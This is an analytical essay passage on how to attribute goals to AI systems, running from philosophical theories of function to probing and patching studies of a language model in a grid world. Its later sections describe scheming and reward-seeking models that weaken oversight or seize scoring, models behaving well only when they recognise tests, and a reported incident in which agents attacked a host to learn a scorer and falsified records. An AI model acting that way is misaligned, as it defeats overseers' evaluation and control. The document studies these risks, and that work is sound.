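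Karen Neander gave a precise version in 1991. On her account, the function of an organism's part is whatever parts of that type did that contributed to the *inclusive fitness* of the organism's ancestors (roughly, the spread of their genes, including through relatives) and caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part. Other philosophers extend the idea to learning. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) includes both natural selection and learning with feedback among the processes that can give something a function.

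*Teleological theories of content* use such functions to explain what inner states are about. They offer a way to deal with the leaver that walks into a painting of an exit. If its inner symbol has the function of marking exits, then the painting has triggered it by mistake, and the symbol doesn't have to mean "exit or painting of one". The theories differ on how to find the function:

- Fred Dretske held that a state represents what selection or learning recruited it to indicate.
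- Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the organism that uses the state, and asks what the state had to correspond to when that use helped the part to survive.
- David Papineau starts with desires. The content of a desire is the effect that selection favoured it for producing.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies the idea to AI. Training a neural network preserves the settings that have the right effects and changes the others, so it can give functions to the network's parts. But Butlin thinks a *goal* needs a particular kind of history. He compares AlexNet, which labels photographs, with DQN, which plays Atari video games. AlexNet's label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, and training simply compares each label with the correct one. DQN's moves change what it sees next, and a move that earns nothing may be necessary for reaching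 a place where points are available. After each move a in state s, training adjusts the estimated value Q(s, a) in proportion to

> R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the best move there. In this way, credit for a reward gradually passes back to the moves that led to it. Butlin concludes that DQN makes its moves because of what they lead to, and so has goals, while AlexNet doesn't.

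By this standard, the CoinRun agent has goals, since it learned to jump over obstacles to reach a reward on the far side. Language models trained only to predict the next word don't qualify, because their predictions in training don't affect the text they see next. Butlin's argument doesn't rule out goals in language models that developers have trained further with reinforcement learning.

### The coin and the frog's dinner

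A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan says the frog's inner state represents frog food, because snapping fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped. One could also say it represents small, dark, moving things, which are what the frog's eyes detect. Some of Dretske's examples are even closer to CoinRun. Certain bacteria contain tiny magnets that lead them down towards mud without oxygen, where they can live. If somebody holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up to their deaths. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. Selection favoured the magnets for indicating the mud by indicating north.

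Training preserved the CoinRun agent's tendency to move right because moving right led to the coin, which produced the reward. On an account like Millikan's, the tendency is probably for getting the coin, since the reward depended on the coin being there, so an agent that runs past the coin is making a mistake. But selection for moving right is an equally true description of every training level, and on that description the agent makes no mistake.

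Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to show what can go wrong when we decide what an inner state represents by looking at the benefit it brought. A mutation lets some kimu see red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to look at red things. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that on her theory the kimu's inner state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski objects that the kimu would eagerly run towards a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf. Avoiding snorf explains why the kimu have the trait, but the location of red things predicts where they will go next. Likewise, the coin explains why the agent learned to move right, but "moving right" predicts what it will do when the coin is elsewhere.

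Dretske responded to the bacteria case by requiring more of a creature's history. The creature must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of signs could stand in for it. Moving the coin around during training has a similar effect, because the reward is no longer tied to a single place. This helps with agents trained that way, but we still can't use it to decide between the two readings for the agent trained without moving the coin.

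Butlin's account gives yet another answer. The agent that jumps at the wall with the coin behind it is failing at its goal, because the goals he means concern greater reward over a whole run. He says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. His account sets a standard for whether the agent's actions succeed, and an agent can fall short of that standard even when its behaviour is entirely predictable.

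### A copy without a past

Donald Davidson imagined chance producing a perfect copy of him in a swamp. The copy, called Swampman, would talk and act exactly as he did. *What really lives in the swamp* sets out how critics use the case against teleological theories. Swampman gives thoughtful answers to questions, so he seems to have representations, but he has no history of selection. If he does have representations, they can't require such a history.

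Suppose a computer fault wrote a file identical to the trained CoinRun agent. The two programs would make the same moves in every possible level, but according to a theory that bases goals on history, only the trained one is trying to do anything. Butlin accepts this conclusion about Swampman, who he thinks wouldn't be an agent at first. Shea also accepts that Swampman would begin with no relevant functions. Defenders add that intuitions about Swampman shouldn't decide the matter, because representation is a scientific category like a biological species. Swampman wouldn't belong to *Homo sapiens* either, if membership depends on descent.

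The two imaginary laboratories raise a similar difficulty without any accident. Their agents are identical, but one was rewarded because it got coins and the other because it reached the end. If the actual cause of the reward determines an agent's goal, the two agents have different goals. Teleological theorists can accept this too, since they generally hold that perfect physical copies can differ in what their states are about. The difference would never show in the agents' behaviour unless someone trained them further.

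Butlin discusses a more practical kind of copy, which developers could make by recording what a reinforcement learning agent does and training a second network to imitate it, correcting each move separately. He denies that the imitator is an agent, because its training never took account of what its moves led to. But if the imitation were perfect, every prediction about the original agent's behaviour would be equally true of the imitator's. An observer who already knew a system's whole policy would learn nothing more about what it would do from its training history.

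No observer is in that position, so training history remains useful as evidence. An imitator that had only seen coins at the end of the level might copy the original perfectly on such levels but behave differently when the coin moved. An observer who knew how developers had trained it would know not to rely too much on its good record on those levels.

### What people use the system for

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, presented in 2026, proposes replacing training history with the purposes people have for a system now. A system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was originally trained to predict the next word. A component has a function if what it does contributes to the purpose of the whole system.

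One objection is that engineers can't intend a component to do anything if they don't know what it does. The proposal's reply is the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracks. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals served that purpose. Parts of a neural network can have functions in the same way.

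The proposal is meant to allow for malfunction and misrepresentation, as theories based on history do, while also fitting researchers' interests. When researchers look inside a model, they usually want to know how its parts help or hinder the tasks people use it for today. The proposal also deals easily with the accidental copy, which gets a function as soon as somebody uses it.

Under the proposal, if people deploy the CoinRun agent to collect coins, its function is to collect coins, and running past one is a failure. But if someone else deployed an identical copy to reach the end of each level, the same run would be a success. This doesn't count against the proposal as an account of functions or of what a component represents, though it does mean that an observer can't infer what a system is trying to do just from what people want it to do.

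### Motives that earn the same reward

Larger AI systems may be capable of goals that the designers of a platform game would not think of, including goals about their own training. In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model* to help predict such goals. It describes a system in terms of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the system that influence its actions. Training strengthens or weakens these patterns according to the actions they produce. The model is used to identify which patterns lead to actions that cause those patterns to survive training and influence the system once people are using it.

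To apply the model, one traces the consequences of an action. A language model writes a program, the program passes some tests, a high score produces a reward, and training strengthens whatever produced the program. That pattern then has more influence in the deployed model, with further effects on the world. A pattern could aim at any of these consequences and still do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, by an organisation that studies risks from AI, describes three broad families, which make different predictions for deployment:

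| What drives the model | Why it does well in training | What to expect in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| It seeks reward, or something close to it, such as being selected for deployment ("fitness-seeking") | The actions it chooses are the ones that training strengthens | It looks for new ways to score well or stay in use, perhaps by taking control of the scoring |
| It has a long-term aim, such as gaining power ("scheming") | Doing well gets it deployed, which gives it better opportunities | It behaves well until it can pursue the aim, and may try to weaken oversight |
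| It has a mixture of habits, such as flattering users or writing a test's expected answers into a program (a "kludge") | Each habit earned reward in situations like those in training | It repeats the habits, but is less likely to pursue wholly new strategies |

In their ideal forms, all of these would cheat on a programming test whenever cheating earned more reward, so cheating doesn't show that a model's objective is reward. The model may only have learned to cheat on that kind of test, which would be less worrying than a general search for ways to get a high score.

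Behaviour in training doesn't distinguish these motives, so the arguments for expecting one or another rely on other considerations, such as simplicity. Seeking reward and pursuing a long-term aim are both simple, in that a single goal covers every situation. But a model with a long-term aim also has to work out, or remember, that doing well now will serve the aim later. Redwood Research suggests that training might let this extra step fade, because the model never needs to act on it, leaving a model that just seeks to do well. Redwood considers it far from certain that models of this kind will arise, and allows that training might instead produce a model with the motives its developers intended. These arguments are speculative, and nobody has shown how much weight to give simplicity against the details of a particular training method.

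Motives may also change after training. According to a 2026 clarification of the behavioural selection model, the model leaves out the effects of an AI system reflecting on what it wants, which might matter most. People's motives owe a great deal to culture as well as natural selection, and AI systems that shared memories or messages might also influence one another's motives. In that case, even a complete record of training would leave out part of the relevant history.

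### When the system can tell it is a test

Langosco and colleagues could distinguish between the agent's possible objectives by moving the coin. It is harder to distinguish a model that tries to help from one that only tries to appear helpful in tests, because the observer needs a situation that the model doesn't take for a test. Any situation the observer builds for this purpose is a test, and the model may recognise it as one.

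A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the evidence from good results. Let q be the probability that a model with the hidden goal mistakes a test for real use. Suppose that it misbehaves exactly when it makes this mistake, and that a helpful model never misbehaves. If the tests are independent, a record of n tests without misbehaviour is 1/(1 − q)ⁿ times as probable for the helpful model as for the model with the hidden goal. If q is a half, ten good results are about a thousand times as probable for the helpful model. If q is one in a hundred, ten good results are only 1.1 times as probable, and a hundred are only 2.7 times as probable. If the model with the hidden goal recognises every test, good results are equally probable for both models, so they can't distinguish between them however many tests are run.

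Researchers have tried to measure recognition mainly by asking models whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use, and by checking whether the reasoning models write before acting mentions being in a test. Recent language models do much better than chance at telling the transcripts apart, though they make mistakes, and some remark that a situation looks like a test. Neither result gives q directly, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question otherwise, and a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

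Recognition also affects some kinds of model more than others. Redwood Research points out that some reward-seeking models might always act as if they were in training, however strong the evidence that they weren't, because doing so would have earned more reward whenever they misjudged their situation. Tests would be a good guide to how such a model behaves in use. Other models might care less about reward once they believed they were deployed, so their remaining motives would have more influence. They could then behave worse than in the tests, or better if those motives were good.

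Some experiments work even when the model knows it is being tested. In what Redwood Research calls an *honest test*, developers truthfully offer a model control over its own weights and training inside a sealed environment, and see what it does. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then not deploy it. A model that wants to be deployed, or has a long-term aim that depends on being deployed, should decline the offer. A model with the intended motives presumably would too. Declining is therefore only weak evidence of good motives, but accepting is fairly strong evidence that something has gone wrong.

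Even this test works only if the model believes the offer. It might expect the developers to step in and retrain it as soon as it misbehaved. If they trained it to decline, it might learn to distrust such offers while keeping the same goal. Developers who repeatedly trained away whatever misbehaviour their tests revealed could end up with a model whose remaining faults those tests couldn't detect. An observer would therefore also need to know whether the developers had used the tests in training, since good results would then be much weaker evidence.

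## Attribution by internal representation, tested on a language model in a grid world

A model that recognises when it is being tested can behave well in tests whatever its goal is. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also look for signs of its beliefs and goals in the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and choosing an action. Arghal and colleagues tried this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They first measured how it behaved in a grid world, then searched its internal activity for a map of the grid and a plan for crossing it.

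The model received each grid as rows of symbols, with A for its own position, G for the goal, # for a wall and an underscore for open floor. The prompt told it to reach G in as few steps as possible, and at each step it chose to move up, down, left or right. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on a side, with six densities of wall, from a fully open floor to a maze without loops. For each combination of size and density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. They compared every move with the best available one, and stopped any run that exceeded 1.5 times the length of the shortest route.

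The model could see the whole grid. When Arghal and colleagues tried hiding the distant squares, it ran into walls and revisited squares. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, also headed for dead ends it had already seen. An observer of such runs couldn't have told whether a model lacked the skill to reach the goal or wasn't pursuing it.

The model's moves were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but only 66.6 per cent of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Limited ability would produce this pattern, so the lower scores don't show that the model tried less hard in large mazes. Testing that would require a separate estimate of its ability, as in the tower-building tests.

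The researchers then altered each grid without making it easier or harder, by reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, exchanging its rows and columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's success or accuracy across 300 pairs of grids. Arghal and colleagues conclude that information relevant to the task, rather than incidental features of particular layouts, drives the model's behaviour.

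This test may not detect a directional bias. If the original grids had no preferred direction, a mirrored grid was as likely to turn up as its original, so reflection would help an agent biased towards moving right as often as it hurt, and the agent's average would stay the same. The high accuracy is better evidence against a fixed habit like the CoinRun agent's, because a model that always moved right couldn't have chosen the best move 97 per cent of the time. Rotating a grid also moves the letter G and the goal together, so it can't show which of them the model responds to.

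### A key with no door

Three further layouts contained a key, marked K. The prompt described it as "Key (can unlock doors)" and explained that the model would pick it up by stepping on its square. In the first layout, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. In all 100 runs, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were non-optimal, and 75 per cent of those went towards the key. Some of them would have gone towards that square by chance even if the key had not been there.

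The third layout had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model took the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, compared with about half if it chose between the paths at random. It may have favoured that path for some reason other than the key, so the best comparison would be how often it took the same path with no key there. It reached the goal slightly less often with the key (71.4 per cent) than without it (75.5 per cent), but with about a hundred runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

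Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. One could go further than they do and ask whether the model responded to the key's role or to its familiar appearance. An agent that wanted keys only to open doors would have ignored K in a grid without doors, as the model did in 83 per cent of runs. In the other 17 per cent, the model behaved more like the agent that wants the yellow rod even when the rod opens nothing. The letter K and the word "key" would be its equivalent of the rod's colour.

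The experiment can't establish this, because the prompt gave the word and the role together. It also told the model that it had to pick up the key before it could open a door. The model may sometimes have followed that instruction without checking whether there was a door, or have believed that there was one. It would then have been treating K as something that fills the role, by mistake. Changing the legend could separate the two explanations:

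| What the prompt says about the objects | If the model responds to the role | If the model responds to the word |
|---|---|---|
| A key unlocks the door in the way | It fetches the key | It fetches the key |
| A pebble unlocks the door in the way, and there is no key | It fetches the pebble | It ignores the pebble |
| A pebble unlocks the door in the way, and the key unlocks nothing | It fetches the pebble | It fetches the key |
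| The key unlocks nothing, and there is no door | It ignores the key | It fetches the key |

The model would probably fall somewhere between the two columns. "It wants keys" doesn't predict most of the runs without a door, and "it wants only to reach G in as few steps as possible" doesn't predict the detours.

### Reading a map from the model's activity

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. For each token, each of the model's layers computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a separate, much smaller program that learns to predict some fact from these activations alone. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations must carry information about that fact.

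Arghal and colleagues trained their probe to predict whether a given square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Its inputs were the square's coordinates and the model's activations from the last few tokens of the prompt, and the training labels were the squares' true contents. The researchers then ran the trained probe on each square of a new grid and assembled the predictions into a map, which they treat as the model's belief about its surroundings.

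A small neural network used as a probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and 75.7 per cent on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, identified 39.1 per cent on grids of that size. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. But the linear probe would presumably have done badly however the model encoded the grid. It receives activations and coordinates side by side and can only add their contributions, so it cannot compute whether the coordinates match a location encoded in the activations.

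The decoded maps were blurred. The probe recognised between 83 and 99 per cent of goal squares, but it also labelled several neighbouring squares as goals. Its best guess was on average less than two steps from the goal's true position, even on the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls. The map's accuracy also fell from about 75 to 60 per cent after the model had written out its reasoning, possibly because the model had moved on from describing the grid to choosing a move.

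Researchers can use a decoded map to check whether a wrong move came from a mistaken belief. Suppose the goal is two squares to the left of the agent, but the decoded map places it to the right. A step to the right takes the agent further from the real goal, but it is the correct move for an agent that wants to reach the goal and believes the map. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and found that, on average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that inaccurate internal maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, account for a substantial share of the model's failures.

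Some of these matches would occur by chance. On an open floor with the goal up and to the right, two of the four moves are optimal, so a wrong map will often make a wrong move look right. Maps with similar errors that didn't come from the model's activations would be a useful comparison. The share also ranged from 88.4 per cent on nearly open grids to 37.4 per cent in the densest mazes, where the model made the most mistakes.

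The reverse comparison is less favourable to the decoded maps. Between 61.1 and 86.6 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, depending on grid size, were right on the true one. Overall, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded maps, compared with about 87 per cent on the true grids. If the decoded maps accurately recorded what the model believed, its moves should have fitted them better than they fitted the true grids, so the probe probably missed information the model was using. Arghal and colleagues think the gap may arise from reducing each blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grids did. But with ten candidates, it is also much easier for any move to count as right.

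They also looked for plans by using another probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a plausible route by extending its own earlier guesses. After the model had reasoned, the best version of the probe predicted the first move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent before reasoning and 25 per cent for random guessing. Before reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would do so in about 0.1 per cent of cases, but that is easy to beat because most routes contain several steps in the same direction.

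### Replacing the activity

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can change the activations and see whether the model acts differently. In *activation patching*, they record activations from one run and insert them into another.

Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept the pairs in which the two grids required different moves and the model chose correctly on both. They then copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. If the copied activations determined the goal location the model acted on, the model should have made the move that suited the grid they came from.

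They patched three layers one at a time, including the layer and tokens from which the probe had read its maps. The model's move didn't change in any of 456 runs. It changed only when they patched all the layers at once, at either the grid's tokens or the token just before the answer. In a control where both grids required the same move, patching never changed the move in 144 runs, so the procedure wasn't simply disrupting the model.

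The researchers conclude that the relevant information is spread over many layers, and they leave establishing causal links to future work. The successful patches don't reveal an internal state that functions as the goal. Replacing every layer's activations for the whole grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and replacing them just before the answer may replace a decision the model has already made.

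*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a more successful combination of the two methods. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello and found that a probe could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the pattern for a black piece on a certain square to the pattern for a white one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This makes a stronger case that the network used its internal board to choose moves, though the board represents what the network believed rather than what it wanted.

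### Representing the goal square and wanting to reach it

If a prompt told the model to stay as far from G as possible, the model would also have to work out where G was. A probe might then recover the same map from its activations, with the same square marked "goal". The map doesn't show whether the model is trying to reach that square or avoid it.

Chalmers discusses this difference in terms of *propositional attitudes*, which are attitudes, such as belief and desire, towards a proposition, something that can be true or false. A system might believe that a war has started or have a war as its goal, and the concept of war would be active in both cases. *Propositional interpretability* aims to identify both the proposition and the attitude. Ideally, it would produce a *thought log*, a running list of everything a system currently believes, wants and intends. For a chess program, the log might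 record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, and then the goal of making that move. To avoid a dispute about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers allows for generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat has the goal that the room be at a certain temperature.

Chalmers distinguishes two principles common in theories of mental content. Under the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. Under the use principle, it represents what it leads the system to act on. Probes rely on correlations, while interventions such as patching test how the system uses a state. Goals depend heavily on use because, roughly, a system wants something when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers therefore thinks that probing suits belief-like states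 but doesn't obviously extend to goals. To train a probe for goals, researchers also need examples in which they already know the goal.

Such examples are hard to find for language models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss this problem for deception probes in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. To label a false statement as deceptive, researchers must first establish what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Both are uncertain for a language model, whereas an observer can usually assume that an animal has a drive such as feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, and infer its beliefs from there.

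In one honesty test that Smith and colleagues discuss, the prompt cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility, and the President asked whether the documents there were safe. Gemini falsely assured him that they were, but it wrote its answer as fiction, starting with a description of itself snapping to attention. It may have been writing a story without intending to deceive anybody. In another test, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under most questioning, and Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed its belief. A researcher who labelled both answers as lies and trained a probe on them could end up detecting something other than deception.

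In the grid world, runs can easily be labelled with the goal stated in the prompt, but a probe trained to distinguish runs prompted to "reach G" from runs prompted to "avoid G" might only learn to recognise the instruction. A run in which the model went out of its way for a useless key would also have the same label as one in which it went straight to G, although an attribution of goals should distinguish them.

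There may also be no single state for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues, who share Dennett's view of beliefs and goals, give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, moves that open a line of attack for another piece. Its opponent can rely on this habit even if each move comes from a general search and nothing inside the program represents discovered attacks. Failing to find a goal representation is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks the goal, especially on an interpretationist view. It is stronger evidence against the claim that a particular internal state explains the behaviour.

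### What the labels take for granted

A probe does not answer the grounding objection, because the researchers themselves connect the model's internal states with squares on the actual grid when they label the training examples. If they swapped the labels "goal" and "wall" throughout, the probe would learn the swapped labels with the same accuracy. Nothing in the activations would show that the labels were wrong, just as nothing in the numbered records showed which agent was the leaver and which was the presser.

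So the probe presupposes what "goal" refers to. This is harmless in the grid world, where the researchers can see which square has the letter G on it. The probe provides evidence that the model's activations vary with the position of that square, including on grids that weren't used to train the probe. But it can't support the view that the model's internal structure determines, by itself, what its states are about.

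Chalmers considers a similar difficulty. If what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings, an interpreter who looks only inside the system can't tell what the state represents. He suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the surroundings or settling for descriptions that don't depend on them as much, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Arghal and colleagues in effect provide facts about the surroundings when they label the squares.

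Their labels also don't distinguish between several things the probe could be detecting. In every basic grid, the square marked G was also the square the prompt told the model to reach and the end of the shortest route, so a probe for any of the three would be equally accurate. To separate them, researchers could put both a G and an H on the grid, vary which one the prompt names as the target, and see which square the existing probe picks out. It would be detecting a letter if it always picked the G, and something closer to a target if it followed the prompt, though the researchers would still have to check whether that internal state affected where the model went.

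*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) gives other examples of this problem. A probe trained to detect whether a statement is true may instead detect whether experts widely believe it, if the two coincide in the training examples. In the Othello network, researchers got very different results when they labelled the pieces by whose turn it was instead of by colour. A researcher who tried only the more obvious labels might have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the network represented the board.

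### Why internal evidence still needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that complete access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying its objectives. They think researchers should begin with what a system does in many different contexts and use that to guide the search of its internals. They borrow an example from a 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and others: nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. For a language model, they suggest varying its training and standing instructions, its prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

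Friedman and Duede distinguish believing something from merely *accepting* it, which means treating it as true for the purpose at hand. If a probe found that the model represents a certain passage as open, the model might believe this, or it might be assuming it because the prompt asks for a short route. Either would guide its moves and fit with its other states. Friedman and Duede say that the way to tell them apart is to change the practical stakes, because a belief should depend on evidence and an assumption may depend on what is at risk. In the grid world, researchers could set a large penalty for running into a wall. If the model then avoided the passage, it might merely have been assuming that the passage was open. It might also have believed this with some doubt, so researchers would need to vary the evidence as well as the penalty.

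The grid-world study supports much of this. The decoded maps became evidence about the model's goal only when Arghal and colleagues compared them with its moves. They trained the plan probe on the model's later moves, and they counted patching as successful only if it changed how the model moved. But internal evidence can also help explain ambiguous behaviour. When the model walks away from G, its moves alone may not show whether it represents G in the wrong place or is pursuing something else. A sufficiently accurate map could distinguish these explanations, but the maps that Arghal and colleagues recovered probably aren't accurate enough to do so for any single move.

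Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act, often stating goals in plain words. Chalmers notes that, at best, this *chain of thought* could serve as a kind of thought log. But it can misreport why a model gave an answer and leave out important beliefs and goals. It is probably most useful where researchers can check it against what the model does.

Investigators had to rely on such records after hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the test, and not by stealing the answers. The investigators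 drew on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, and much of the work they assigned one another was about making false successes look genuine. Both facts fit an interest in the scorer better than an interest in the answers. METR stated its conclusion cautiously. It had left much of the reading to AI agents it described as often unreliable and inclined to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some falsified records, although those METR found were small and obvious tests. The investigators also had no access to the main model involved, so they couldn't test it in a new situation where the two motives would have led to different actions.
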